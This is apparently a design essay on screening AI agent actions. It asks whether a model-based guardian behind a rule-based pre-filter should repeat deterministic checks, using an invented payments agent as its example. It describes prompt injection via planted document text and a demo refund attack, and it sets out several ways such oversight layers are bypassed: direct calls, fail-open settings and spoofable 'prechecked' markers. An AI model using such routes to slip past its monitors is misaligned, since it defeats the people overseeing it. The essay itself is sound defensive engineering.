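# Repeating deterministic checks in an AI guardian that sits behind a pre-filter

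## A cheap filter, an AI guardian and a check done twice

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or paying bills, and other software carries them out. Some of the chosen actions would do harm, either because the model has misread its instructions or because an attacker has planted instructions in a document the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Developers therefore screen actions before they are carried out, and some do so in two stages.

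The pre-filter is ordinary code that runs first and applies deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input. Examples are a format test, an approved list or a spending limit. The AI guardian runs behind it and consists of a model that approves or refuses a proposed action, together with the code around that model. The pre-filter's rules cost almost nothing to run, but they cover only the cases somebody foresaw. The model can also assess unforeseen cases, though every verdict takes time and money, and carefully written text can mislead it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that already screen actions in this order.

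An automated search has produced much the same design. In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise the control code around an agent in response to evidence of new attacks. One of the resulting programs blocks any action that matches an explicit prohibition, lets read-only and routine actions run, and sends everything else to a second model, which must answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". A comment in the code says the fast path for routine actions cuts the cost of running the model and avoids needless refusals.

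A builder may want some important rules in both stages. A repeated check is a deterministic check that the pre-filter applies and the guardian applies again. The guardian's copy is also code, not a line in the model's prompt asking it to watch for large payments. For example, *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the workflow software maker Temporal, runs hard rules after the model and lets them override its verdict. One reason to trust code over the model on these rules, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is that hostile text in a request can also reach the model that rates the request's risk and may cause it to rate the risk as low.

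### One payment, from proposal to bank

The running example below uses invented figures. A payments agent proposes 100,000 actions a day, and the pre-filter sorts them as follows.

| Pre-filter's decision | Share | Actions a day | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 90,000 | Read-only lookups run at once |
| Reject | 2% | 2,000 | Payments that break a hard rule stop |
| Refer | 8% | 8,000 | The guardian approves or refuses |

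A payment must meet three hard rules: its format must be valid, its payee must be on the approved list, and its amount must be at most $5,000. One rule check takes 0.05 milliseconds. One guardian call takes 1.5 seconds and costs $0.004.

Suppose the agent reads an invoice from a paper supplier and proposes to pay $3,200. The pre-filter tests whether the action is a read-only lookup. It isn't, so the three hard rules run. The account number is well formed, the supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so after about 0.15 milliseconds the pre-filter refers the payment to the guardian. The guardian's model reads the proposal alongside the invoice, the purchase order and the employee's original request. It may find that the company paid this same invoice last week or that nobody ordered any paper, neither of which a format test or spending limit would detect. If the model approves,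 the payment code sends an instruction to the bank. That code is the point of use, where the action takes effect.

Most proposals never reach the guardian. A request for an account balance runs as soon as the pre-filter clears it, and the pre-filter stops a proposal to pay $7,500.

Rules can prevent many policy violations and attacks without a guardian. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a runtime that checks every action an agent proposes against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the runtime and none with it. On another benchmark, the runtime cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. If it blocked every forbidden call there too, the remaining successful attacks must have used calls that the policy permits, and a guardian is meant to catch attacks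 of that kind.

### Rejecting and clearing

The payments pre-filter does two jobs that are easy to confuse. As a rejecting filter, it refuses clearly forbidden actions and passes the rest to the guardian. As a clearing filter, it lets clearly safe actions run without the guardian seeing them. In code, both are a few lines of rules ahead of a model call, but their mistakes have different consequences. The guardian still examines a payment that a rejecting filter wrongly passes, whereas a payment that a clearing filter wrongly clears goes straight to the point of use.

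Suppose an engineer marks every tool whose name begins with "get" as read-only. Months later, a colleague adds a tool named "get_refund", which moves money. The pre-filter classifies the call as a lookup and clears it without calling the guardian, so the refund goes out. Even if the guardian has perfect copies of all three hard rules, they never run. A better clearing rule or a check at the point of use could have stopped the refund.

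A repeated check inside the guardian can therefore act only on the 8,000 actions that the pre-filter refers each day and on anything that reaches the guardian by another route. Even a carefully written check has no effect on the 90,000 actions that the pre-filter clears.

The order of the rules inside the pre-filter matters for the same reason. The program that Xiong and colleagues print checks for prohibited actions before it checks for the fast path, so it blocks an action that fits both descriptions. If the two checks were swapped, that action would run without reaching the reviewing model.

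### Veto and confirmation

When two stages can disagree, the system needs a way to combine their verdicts. A veto rule lets any one stage refuse, while a confirmation rule upholds a refusal only if a later stage agrees.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine two diagnostic tests. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, work out the consequences of both policies. One is to "believe the positive", so that a single positive result settles the diagnosis. The other is to "believe the negative", so that both tests must come back positive. Their formulas carry over to a pipeline if "positive" means "refuse". Let c₁ and c₂ be the shares of forbidden actions that the two stages refuse, and a₁ and a₂ the shares of legitimate actions that they allow. Then:

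- a veto catches c₁ + (1 − c₁)c₂ of the forbidden actions and allows a₁a₂ of the legitimate ones;
- confirmation catches c₁c₂ of the forbidden actions and allows a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂ of the legitimate ones.

Take two stages that each catch 90% of forbidden actions and allow 95% of legitimate ones. If either stage can veto an action, the pair catches 99% of forbidden actions and allows 90.25% of legitimate ones. If a block needs confirmation from both stages, the pair catches 81% and allows 99.75%. A veto therefore stops more harm but raises more false alarms, while confirmation does the reverse. Network security has long faced the same tradeoff. The *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes detectors that run side by side, where an alarm from either is enough. The pair may find more attacks but also produce more false positives. The survey also covers chained designs, in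 which a later detector confirms suspicious traffic to keep false alarms down.

The payments pipeline contains both arrangements. Its hard rules are vetoes, so the pre-filter blocks a $7,500 payment whatever the justification. The part of the pre-filter that clears safe actions works like confirmation. If an action is not clearly safe, the pre-filter flags it, and the pipeline blocks it only if the guardian agrees. A harmful action can therefore get through if either stage misses it, as the pre-filter missed the "get_refund" tool.

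The formulas assume that the two tests are independent once the patient's true condition is fixed, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Böttcher and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, for instance when the same bias affects repeated readings of an image. Two copies of one deterministic rule are the extreme case, because they always return the same verdict for the same payment and approved list. If a fraudster has got onto that list, the pre-filter and the guardian's copy of the rule both accept the fraudster's invoice. The second copy catches nothing that the first one missed, so repeating the rule cannot reach the 99% in the example above.

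So an exact repeat of a check can help only on inputs that the pre-filter did not check.

### Calls that arrive without the pre-filter

A standalone call is a call that reaches the guardian without the pre-filter having run on that input. Nobody has to attack the system to produce one. In the payments company it might happen in any of these ways:

- A team builds a new refunds service, finds the guardian's address in the internal documentation and calls it directly, unaware that a pre-filter exists.
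- Engineers write a test harness that feeds recorded payments to the guardian to measure its accuracy. This is harmless until somebody points the harness at the live payment system.
- A retry job collects payments that timed out and submits them to the guardian alone. If a clerk has corrected an amount in the meantime, the pre-filter ran on the old payment and never on the new one.
- A month-end batch script sends several thousand payments straight to the guardian, because its author wanted to save a step.
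- The pre-filter is down, or an operator has switched it off, and traffic flows around it.

Such gaps open easily. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people who build agents with the company's tools, warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so the check does not run again if that agent hands work to another. The guide also warns that applications built on OpenAI's general programming interfaces do not automatically inherit the reviewer that Codex uses. A developer who assumes they do has an agent with no reviewer at all. This is worse than a standalone call, but in both cases the developer relied on a check that ran somewhere else.

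If the database that holds the approved list stops responding, the payee check can return neither yes nor no, and what the code does next depends on a decision somebody made in advance. A check that cannot give a verdict fails closed if it refuses the request and fails open if it allows it. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists failing open as one of them. According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, designers typically choose it because they want the product to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down.

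Both settings are in use. *LEANGUARD* fails closed. For agents that do security work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for single agents and groups of agents, compares guardrail systems including LlamaFirewall, which ran with scanner errors set to fail open. With that setting, a scanner crash has the same effect as a clean result.

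For the payments company, failing closed means that the day's 10,000 payments wait until the database recovers. That is safe, but such a delay can lead someone to propose switching the filter off. The effect of failing open depends on which half of the pre-filter fails. If the hard rules fail open, unchecked payments go on to the guardian, where each becomes a standalone call and a repeated check would help. If the clearing rule fails open, it treats every action as safe, so payments run without reaching the guardian and a repeated check there would do nothing.

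Suppose the month-end script sends the guardian a proposal to pay $48,000 to a company that is not on the approved list. If the guardian doesn't repeat the pre-filter's checks, only the model's judgement can stop the payment. The model may well refuse, but its prompt may not mention the $5,000 limit, because the people who wrote it expected the pre-filter to check amounts, and a tidy invoice for $48,000 can look ordinary. A repeated check in code would refuse the payment every time, provided that the code and its list are right.

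On an ordinary day, though, the same line of code runs on 8,000 payments that have just passed the identical test, and the company has to maintain two copies of each rule. The guardian's builder has to decide whether the protection justifies enforcing rules that the pre-filter already enforces.

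## Deciding which stage must enforce a rule

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) addressed a similar question about computer networks, asking which part should guarantee that data arrives intact. Their end-to-end argument is that some functions can "completely and correctly be implemented only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends of the connection. The network in between can do part of the work, but only to improve performance.

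The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet for errors on the way, but it can't detect a faulty disk or a bug in the software at either end. The program therefore still has to read the finished copy back from the second disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. Once the program does that, the network's checks only reduce how often the program has to copy the file again.

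Programmers at MIT had relied on their network's intermediate checks. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, the machines connecting local networks, but not while the data sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time, it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

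### The end of a payment

In the payments company, the agent is at one end and the payment code is at the other. The company is screening the agent, so only the payment code can serve as a trustworthy end. Clark later had to deal with untrustworthy ends too. Rickard recounts in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when many internet users might not have had other people's interests at heart.

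Suppose a small program between the guardian and the payment code converts dollars to cents, and a bug makes it convert twice. The $3,200 payment to the paper supplier becomes $320,000. The pre-filter and the guardian both checked $3,200, so repeating the limit in either stage, however many times, would not catch the error. Only a check on the final amount, in the payment code, would stop the payment.

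On this view, the pre-filter's hard rules are a performance aid. They refuse 2,000 payments a day before the company pays for a model call, and the company could safely remove them if the payment code applied the same rules. The analogy is limited because a file transfer program can discover damage afterwards and send the file again, but a company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The payment code therefore has to run its test before it contacts the bank.

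Any stage can check whether an account number is well formed, but only the application at the end can catch some duplicates. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can discard a packet it has delivered twice, but if an application times out and repeats its request, the two requests look like different messages and only the application can match them. The company's retry job can cause this problem. If the bank receives the instruction to pay $3,200 but its reply gets lost, the job submits the payment again. The new proposal meets all three hard rules, and the guardian's model may see only that the first attempt timed out. The payment code can prevent the duplicate by attaching a reference number to each invoice and never sending the same one twice.

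Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn that a designer must identify the ends carefully. In a live phone call, for instance, accepting a damaged packet is better than waiting for a clean one, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. For a recorded message, waiting is better. At the payments company, if the agent only drafts payments and a clerk releases them each afternoon, the end is the code behind the clerk's release button, and a test that ran in the morning may be out of date by then.

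### Every access, and several layers

Computer security has had a stricter rule since the 1970s, called complete mediation, which requires a system to check authority for every access to every object. The rule applies during normal running and also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when retry jobs run and operators switch filters off. Under the rule, designers should be skeptical of storing a check's result to save time, and a system that does so must update the result whenever the permissions change.

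A guardian that relies on the pre-filter is using the result of an earlier check. Normally that result is a fraction of a second old and the risk is small. But suppose a payment passes the payee rule at 5 p.m., times out and waits overnight in the retry queue. At 6 p.m. the company learns that the supplier is a front for fraud and removes it from the approved list. Unless one of the stages checks the payee again, the money goes out in the morning.

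A single check satisfies complete mediation as long as every payment must pass through it and its verdict is current. A second copy helps meet the requirement only if it covers a route that the first one misses.

The argument for having several protections comes from defence in depth, a principle with a long history in nuclear engineering. According to Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, the industry had used the idea for years before 1988, when an international advisory group first described five levels of it after the Chernobyl accident. The group's stated purpose was to compensate for human and mechanical failures. Nuclear Engineering International summarises the levels:

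1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Detect and control the departures that occur.
3. Use safety features, systems and procedures to prevent damage to the reactor core.
4. Limit the consequences of an accident.
5. Limit the consequences of any release of radiation.

A 2024 publication from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, applies the same idea of multiple levels of protection to failures of organisations and people as well as equipment.

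Each of the five levels does a different job. In the payments company, the hard rules prevent forbidden payments, the guardian looks for suspicious ones among the rest, and a daily comparison with the bank's records limits the loss from any that get through. Defence in depth therefore strongly supports putting a guardian behind a pre-filter, but gives much weaker support to copying the pre-filter's payee test into the guardian, which would repeat the same layer. The layers also have to be independent, which even nuclear engineers don't always achieve. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the barriers around a nuclear site all detect or delay an intruder and depend on somebody responding.

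### The case against testing twice

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, thinks programmers should never repeat a check. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) compares a call from one piece of software to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must supply a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but does not have to deal with heavier packages. Meyer calls the customer's obligation a precondition, which a component assumes its caller has already met, and the courier's obligation a postcondition.

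Under design by contract, a programmer may put a condition in a routine's precondition or in a test inside the routine (the piece of code that does the work), "but never in both". Meyer calls this an absolute rule. Meyer argues that redundant checks do harm, contrary to the many textbooks that recommend adding them just in case and regard them as harmless. Every extra check adds software that could contain faults and so seems to need checks of its own. Meyer considers complexity the worst obstacle to reliable software.

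Double testing also makes it unclear who is responsible for a bug. If a contract assigns each condition to one party, a broken precondition always means a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition always means a bug in the routine. Without that division, programmers can always blame someone else, as Gotshalks (2009) notes in lecture slides on the method.

Suppose the payments company raises its limit from $5,000 to $8,000. The pre-filter team changes its rule the same day, but nobody remembers the copy in the guardian. A $7,500 payment now passes the pre-filter, the guardian refuses it, and the supplier complains. The pre-filter team correctly says that the limit allows the payment, while the guardian team sees a correct refusal under the old limit in its own code. With a single copy of the rule, the company would have needed to ask only one team and change one line.

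Meyer observes that a general-purpose routine often lacks the context to handle an abnormal case. This is another reason to put the test in the caller, which has that context. A guardian can refuse a $7,500 payment, but only the service that proposed it can find out whether the invoice covers two separate orders or whether a manager should approve it.

A precondition does not require every caller to write a test. The caller must guarantee the condition, but sometimes an earlier step has already done so. If only the last line of the pre-filter can call the guardian, the hard rules have always run by the time the guardian starts. A test inside the guardian would then be unnecessary, since it could refuse something only if the two copies of the rules disagreed.

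### Callers that keep the contract

Meyer's rule depends on the caller being software whose author knows the contract and tries to keep it, as supporters of the method acknowledge. Eiffel's *ET*, part of the language's official documentation, tells programmers never to test a precondition inside a routine, but adds that contracts do not cover user input or external devices. Gotshalks gives the example of a program that requires a person to press a number key. The program can't make the person comply, so it needs an input subsystem to turn unreliable messages from outside into reliable ones before they reach the code where contracts apply.

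So even the strictest opponents of double testing want a check where outside messages come in. They disagree with defensive programmers less than the slogans on each side suggest, and much of the dispute is about where a system's edge lies.

Whether the guardian must enforce the hard rules itself depends on who can call it. If it is a function inside the same program as the pre-filter, and no other code can reach it, its builder controls every caller and can make passing the rules a precondition. If the guardian has its own network address, which the refunds team can find in the internal documentation, it may receive calls from unknown or untrusted callers. It then needs to check the rules as ordinary input validation, even though most inputs have already passed them.

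The precondition is worth writing down in either case. The Eiffel documentation attributes the June 1996 crash of the Ariane 5 rocket, a $500 million loss, to the incorrect reuse of a software module from Ariane 4. It concludes that reusing software without documenting its contract is worse than not reusing it. The refunds team that calls the guardian directly makes the same kind of mistake, and one sentence in the guardian's documentation might prevent it.

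By default, Eiffel also tests preconditions while a program runs. The documentation treats this mainly as a way to find bugs, and says that developers can usually reduce or switch off the monitoring at release, because a correct program never breaks its contracts. That reasoning doesn't apply to security, where an attacker may break the contract on purpose. But the guardian's builder can still treat a failed precondition as a fault in the caller. If a $48,000 payment reaches the guardian, the guardian should refuse it and report that something has skipped the pre-filter. This answers Meyer's worry about blame, because the report identifies who broke the contract.

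Even a careful caller can test a condition and be wrong by the time it makes the call, as Meyer concedes in a sidebar on programs that run in parallel. In the example, one program sees a free place in a queue with limited space, but another program fills it first. Suppose the payments company adds a rule that no supplier may receive more than $20,000 a day. A supplier has already received $15,000 when two invoices for $4,000 each arrive together. The pre-filter tests each invoice against the $15,000 total and accepts both, and so does a copy of the rule in the guardian. The supplier ends the day with $23,000. To enforce this limit, the company has to test and update the total in one indivisible step, as part of sending the payment.

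### The guardian or the payment code

These are reasons to put a hard rule in the payment code rather than the guardian. The table compares the options in four situations where a payment exceeds the $5,000 limit. It assumes that all the company's money, including refunds, leaves through the same payment code, and that the guardian runs any hard rules before it calls its model.

| Where the limit runs | Agent proposes $7,500 | Script sends $48,000 straight to the guardian | Pre-filter wrongly clears a $9,000 refund | New service sends $9,000 straight to the payment code |
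|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter only | Stops at once | Depends on the model | Goes out | Goes out |
| Guardian only | Stops before the model runs | Stops before the model runs | Goes out | Goes out |
| Payment code only | Stops, but the model may run first | Stops, but the model may run first | Stops | Stops |
| Pre-filter and guardian | Stops at once | Stops before the model runs | Goes out | Goes out |
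| Pre-filter and payment code | Stops at once | Stops, but the model may run first | Stops | Stops |

If both the pre-filter and the payment code enforce the limit, they stop all four payments. A third copy in the guardian wouldn't stop any more. It would save a model call on the $48,000 payment and give the script's author an earlier refusal, which may be worth having but doesn't improve safety. The guardian's builder originally asked about enforcing the limit in the pre-filter and the guardian, which would leave two of the four routes open.

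*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) also advises enforcing hard limits just before an action runs. A "policy engine", which is ordinary code outside the model, intercepts each action and can consider what the agent did earlier as well as the action itself. One example policy stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

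Saboo and Dong (2026), two Google employees, divide the work in a similar way in their demonstration, *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. They built an agent that handles refunds and attacked it with a message demanding $10,000 for a $149 order. A gateway runs the same checking function on both the incoming message and the database update that would record the refund. The function tests the refund against the order's value only on the update, where the amount is final. The code is only a sketch, and running the check at this stage doesn't fix its badly written rule, which looks for the text "149.00" anywhere in the update and so would pass a refund of $1149.00.

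The payment code can require proof that the guardian approved this exact payment, though it can't replace the guardian's reading of the invoice. In Saboo and Dong's demonstration, the agent signs each refund with a cryptographic key, and a guard in front of the database verifies the signature before it writes anything. That signature shows which agent made the request, but an agent tricked by an attacker would sign a $10,000 refund too. If the guardian signed its approvals instead, the payment code could reject any payment that the guardian never checked or whose amount had changed since approval.

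Sometimes the builder can't enforce a rule at the point of use. A firm that sells a guardian to other companies doesn't control their payment systems, and a team inside a large company may not have permission to change the code that talks to the bank. Other agents have no single point of use. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer may delete a file, install a program or send data over the network, and no single piece of code performs all of those actions. In such cases, the best substitute is the last place that every action has to pass through, such as the program that executes the agent's commands. The guardian is the right place to enforce a hard rule if it is that last place, or if the builder controls nothing after it.

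### When the rules and the model disagree

A system that combines hard rules with a model needs a policy for payments on which the two give different results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an unusually explicit one. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, improves the prompts of other AI agents, most of which review contracts. One model drafts a change to a prompt, called a patch, and another model, the Teacher, grades it, but neither can apply it. An orchestrator, the only component with access to tools, first runs four deterministic checks. They limit how many examples and edits a patch may add, search it for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the patched prompt still has a valid structure and the same output format.

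Let M(p) be 1 if patch p passes all four mechanical checks and 0 if it fails any. Let T(p) be 1 if the Teacher approves. The orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

which means that both must equal 1. It then tests the patched prompt and keeps the patch only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S),

where S is the old prompt, S ⊕ p is the patched one and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes.

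In Wahi's words, "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse". The formula itself is a veto arrangement like the payments company's and ranks neither side above the other. Wahi's ranking adds a ban on building any path that lets the model's approval waive a failed rule.

Wahi's main reason is that people and programs can learn to satisfy a model. The Teacher reads text that another model has written to win its approval, and that model can revise and resubmit a rejected patch up to three times. A model can also read correctly and still judge badly. In one of Wahi's tests, a model gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Four rounds of rewriting the instructions never raised a judge's exact agreement with reference scores above the initial 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only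 when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score.

A payments guardian faces similar pressure if a fraudster can keep altering an invoice until one version passes. Persuasive wording won't get an invoice past a spending limit, but splitting a large invoice into several small ones may.

In PROCTOR, the orchestrator both runs the mechanical checks and applies the patch, so the rules are enforced where the patch is applied and the Teacher has no copy of them. When the Teacher rejects a patch, the revised version goes through the mechanical checks again before the Teacher sees it. The payments company's retry job skips that step when it sends a corrected payment only to the guardian. Running the mechanical checks first also takes little compute. Wahi estimates that they use practically no tokens (the small units of text that models process), while a Teacher's verdict uses around ten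 thousand and a full test of the patched prompt uses tens of millions.

The production evidence is thinner than the design. Over roughly fifty rounds of changes, Wahi counts 13 cases in which PROCTOR's deterministic gates rejected or reversed something:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent's score fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
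| A placeholder replaced the scoring instructions | 1 |
| The agent passed a test that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The mechanical checks and the Teacher had both accepted all six patches that were later reversed, including one that cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only the test afterwards caught them, and a payments company can't run an equivalent test, because it can't send a payment experimentally and take it back. The check rejected the two patches with too many examples because it allowed only one, although the models were following written instructions that allowed three. Wahi reports elsewhere in the paper that an early version of the system had accepted the placeholder change and that only a human audit caught it.

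That leaves three clear cases in which a hard rule blocked a dangerous patch. Since the rules run before the Teacher, nobody knows whether the Teacher would have rejected those patches too. Wahi presents the work as a field report. The test suites have 9 to 100 cases, mostly under 20, and the models all come from one family, with one run per measurement. The report shows that a team can run such a system in production, but it doesn't measure how much harm the ranking prevents.

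Díaz and colleagues divide the work between rules and models in a similar way. A company can test and audit its rules, but a simple rule can't tell whether an agent that reads a document and then sends an email is summarising it for its user or leaking it to a thief. Models handle such cases better, but Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. The paper offers guidance without experimental support, and Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational" in their summary of it.

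Any firm limit will eventually block a legitimate payment, and somebody must be able to make an exception. PROCTOR lets a model make one in a single case. The orchestrator normally rejects a patch with more than two edits, but it accepts up to five if the model that diagnoses failures has called for a larger restructuring. That model's judgment can therefore loosen a rule that is supposed to be immune to persuasion, although the cap of five still limits the damage. Google's example gives the power to a person instead. The policy engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The payments company could do the same by letting a manager authorise a particular $7,500 payment and having the payment code verify the authorisation. If it let the guardian's model raise the limit for invoices that look urgent, fraudsters would make their invoices look urgent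 to get larger payments approved.

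## Finding the calls that skip the pre-filter

The guardian's builder may not know everyone who calls it. Four steps will show whether it needs its own hard rules:

1. List every program that calls the guardian.
2. Mark the ones whose inputs pass through the pre-filter first.
3. Write down everything the guardian assumes about its input.
4. Call the guardian directly with inputs that the pre-filter would reject, and require a refusal every time.

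### A retry job that nobody mentioned

At the payments company, the builder of the guardian asks colleagues who uses it and searches the company's code for the guardian's address. That turns up the pre-filter, the refunds service, the month-end script and the test harness. The builder also compares two logs from the same day. The pre-filter referred 8,000 payments, but the guardian gave 8,180 verdicts. The refunds service accounts for 120 of the extra verdicts, and the requests for the other 60 all arrived just after 2 a.m.

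The calls came from a nightly retry job that the bank connection team wrote in the spring to resubmit timed-out payments. The code search missed it because the job reads the guardian's address from a settings file. The job also logs in with the pre-filter's password, so its calls look like the pre-filter's own.

The builder next asks whether the retried payments have been through the pre-filter. The bank team says yes, because the pre-filter checked each one the day before. But a payment or the approved list may have changed overnight, so the builder asks whether the pre-filter has checked each payment exactly as it is now, under the current rules.

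| Caller | Calls | Has the pre-filter checked this exact input? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter | 8,000 a day | Yes, a moment earlier |
| Refunds service | 120 a day | No |
| Nightly retry job | 60 a night | Perhaps, but up to a day earlier |
| Month-end script | 3,000 a month | No |
| Test harness | Varies | No, but its copy of the guardian can't reach the bank |

One day's logs would have missed the month-end script if nobody had mentioned it, so the comparison should cover at least a full month.

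The builder lists the guardian's assumptions by reading its code and prompt and asking what would have to be true for each line to make sense. The guardian assumes that the account number is well formed, that the payee is on today's approved list, that the amount is in dollars and at most $5,000, and that the attached invoice belongs to this payment. The prompt also includes the claim that the payment "has passed policy checks". That claim may be false for a retried payment, and it gives the model a reason to check less carefully.

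The pre-filter could reject an endless variety of inputs, so the direct-call test uses a sample that covers every rule. For the spending limit, the builder tries payments of $5,000.01 and $48,000 and one with no amount. The builder writes similar cases for the other rules and adds the 2,000 payments that the pre-filter rejected the day before, then sends them all to a copy of the guardian that has no connection to the bank. If every payment needs a model call, running the 2,000 payments one after another costs $8 and takes 50 minutes.

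If the guardian has no hard rules and its model refuses 1,950 of the 2,000, the test has failed, because the other 50 would have reached the payment code. The 1,950 refusals don't necessarily show that the model applied the rules, either. It may have refused a $7,500 payment because the invoice looked odd, and might approve the same amount on a tidier invoice. The test should use convincing paperwork and require each refusal to name the rule that the payment broke.

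The retry job needs its own test. The builder lets a $3,200 payment pass the pre-filter and time out, changes the amount to $7,500 and waits for the job to resubmit it. If the guardian approves the changed payment, the easiest fix is to send retried payments back through the pre-filter, which would add about 9 milliseconds of checking a night. This fix wouldn't stop jobs written later from skipping the pre-filter.

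### A marker that outsiders could supply

Next.js, a framework for building websites, lets developers run code before it matches a request to a page. Its makers used to call this code middleware and now call it proxy. Some applications use it to turn away visitors who haven't logged in, which makes it a rejecting filter.

Middleware can send a request to its own site, which could trigger the middleware again in an endless loop. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that Next.js prevented this by adding a header, a labelled line sent with a web request, to show that the middleware had already run. The server then skipped the middleware for any request with that header. But anyone who sends a web request can set its headers, so an outsider could add this one and skip the login check. An application that checked access nowhere else would then serve the page.

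Vercel, the company behind Next.js, received the report on 27 February 2025. It gave the report low priority at first because only old versions seemed affected. It confirmed the flaw on 14 March, released the first patches on 17 and 18 March, and published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-29927 on 21 March. The patched server discards the header if it fails validation.

Sites hosted on Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare Workers were never exposed, because these services handle routing in a separate system. Vercel describes its own protection as incidental. Self-hosted applications were vulnerable, but a developer who tested the same code only on Vercel would have found nothing wrong.

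The payments company could make this mistake even without an attacker. Suppose each proposal has a field named "prechecked", and the guardian skips its own rules when the field is set. The retry job stores the whole proposal and resubmits it after a clerk has changed the amount. The guardian then skips its rules for a payment that nobody has checked. The guardian should ignore any such marker unless it can verify who set the marker and for which payment. The direct-call test should send every forbidden payment twice, once with the marker and once without.

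Under current Next.js guidance, developers may use the proxy to "pre-filter unauthorized users", but it "should not be your only line of defense". Most security checks belong as close as possible to the data. If the function that fetches a user's record also checks the visitor's login, the check runs wherever a developer calls that function, even if the developer has forgotten about the check.

The later check can also catch problems that the early one misses. The proxy may run on every page, so Next.js advises developers to have it read only the cookie in the visitor's browser and avoid slow database lookups. A check near the data can look up the session in the database and may find that an administrator has ended it, even though the cookie still looks valid. Similarly, the guardian's payee rule could catch a payee removed from the approved list that day if it read the live list while the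 pre-filter used a copy from that morning.

A filter can also lose coverage without an attack. Developers use a setting called a matcher to choose which addresses the proxy covers, and the sample proxy in the authentication guide skips every address that begins with "api". Next.js' *proxy.js*, a reference page updated in November 2026, warns that changing the matcher or moving a function to another address "can silently remove Proxy coverage". A list of callers goes out of date in the same way, which is a good reason to run the direct-call test automatically with every release.

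In May 2026, Vercel released fixes for more flaws, beyond the one patched in 2025, that let requests bypass middleware or proxy authorization. One involved the address of a site's default language, and another remained because an earlier fix was incomplete. As before, the flaws affected applications that relied on that layer to decide who had access.

### An assumption that stopped being true

The Eiffel documentation warns about reused software with the example of an Ariane 5 rocket that was lost without any attack. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces the loss to a check that engineers had left out after careful thought.

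The rocket tracked its motion with two identical units, one active and one on standby. In both, the software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. Engineers had analysed the code and found seven variables that might cause an overflow error. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was correct for the velocity value on Ariane 4, which used the system first.

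On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The conversion failed in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up. The software that failed was for aligning the units before lift-off and was no longer needed. Engineers had kept it running into the flight because Ariane 4 sometimes needed to restart a countdown quickly.

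A builder who leaves the spending limit out of the guardian reasons, much as those engineers did, that the value can't be too large, so checking it wastes time. That reasoning may be sound at first, but Lions criticises how little chance later reviewers had of noticing when it stopped being sound. The source code contained no justification for the missing protection, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Either a written declaration of the unit's limits or a ground test using simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have revealed the mismatch.

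The inquiry recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives. This is the third step of the guardian's procedure. The European Space Agency's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), promised that the system's designers would learn how each piece of equipment behaves, including when it fails, and that the equipment's makers would learn how the rocket uses it in flight. For the payments company, this means the guardian's team publishes its list of assumptions, and other teams describe their payments before they start calling the guardian.

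Such a list can catch a fault that the direct-call test would miss. Suppose the company opens a London office, and its invoices arrive in pounds. The pre-filter compares the number with 5,000 without checking the currency, so it accepts £4,900, which is well over $5,000. The test misses this because it sends only payments that the pre-filter would reject, and a copy of the rule in the guardian would accept the payment too. Someone who reads "the amount is in dollars" on the list might notice the problem.

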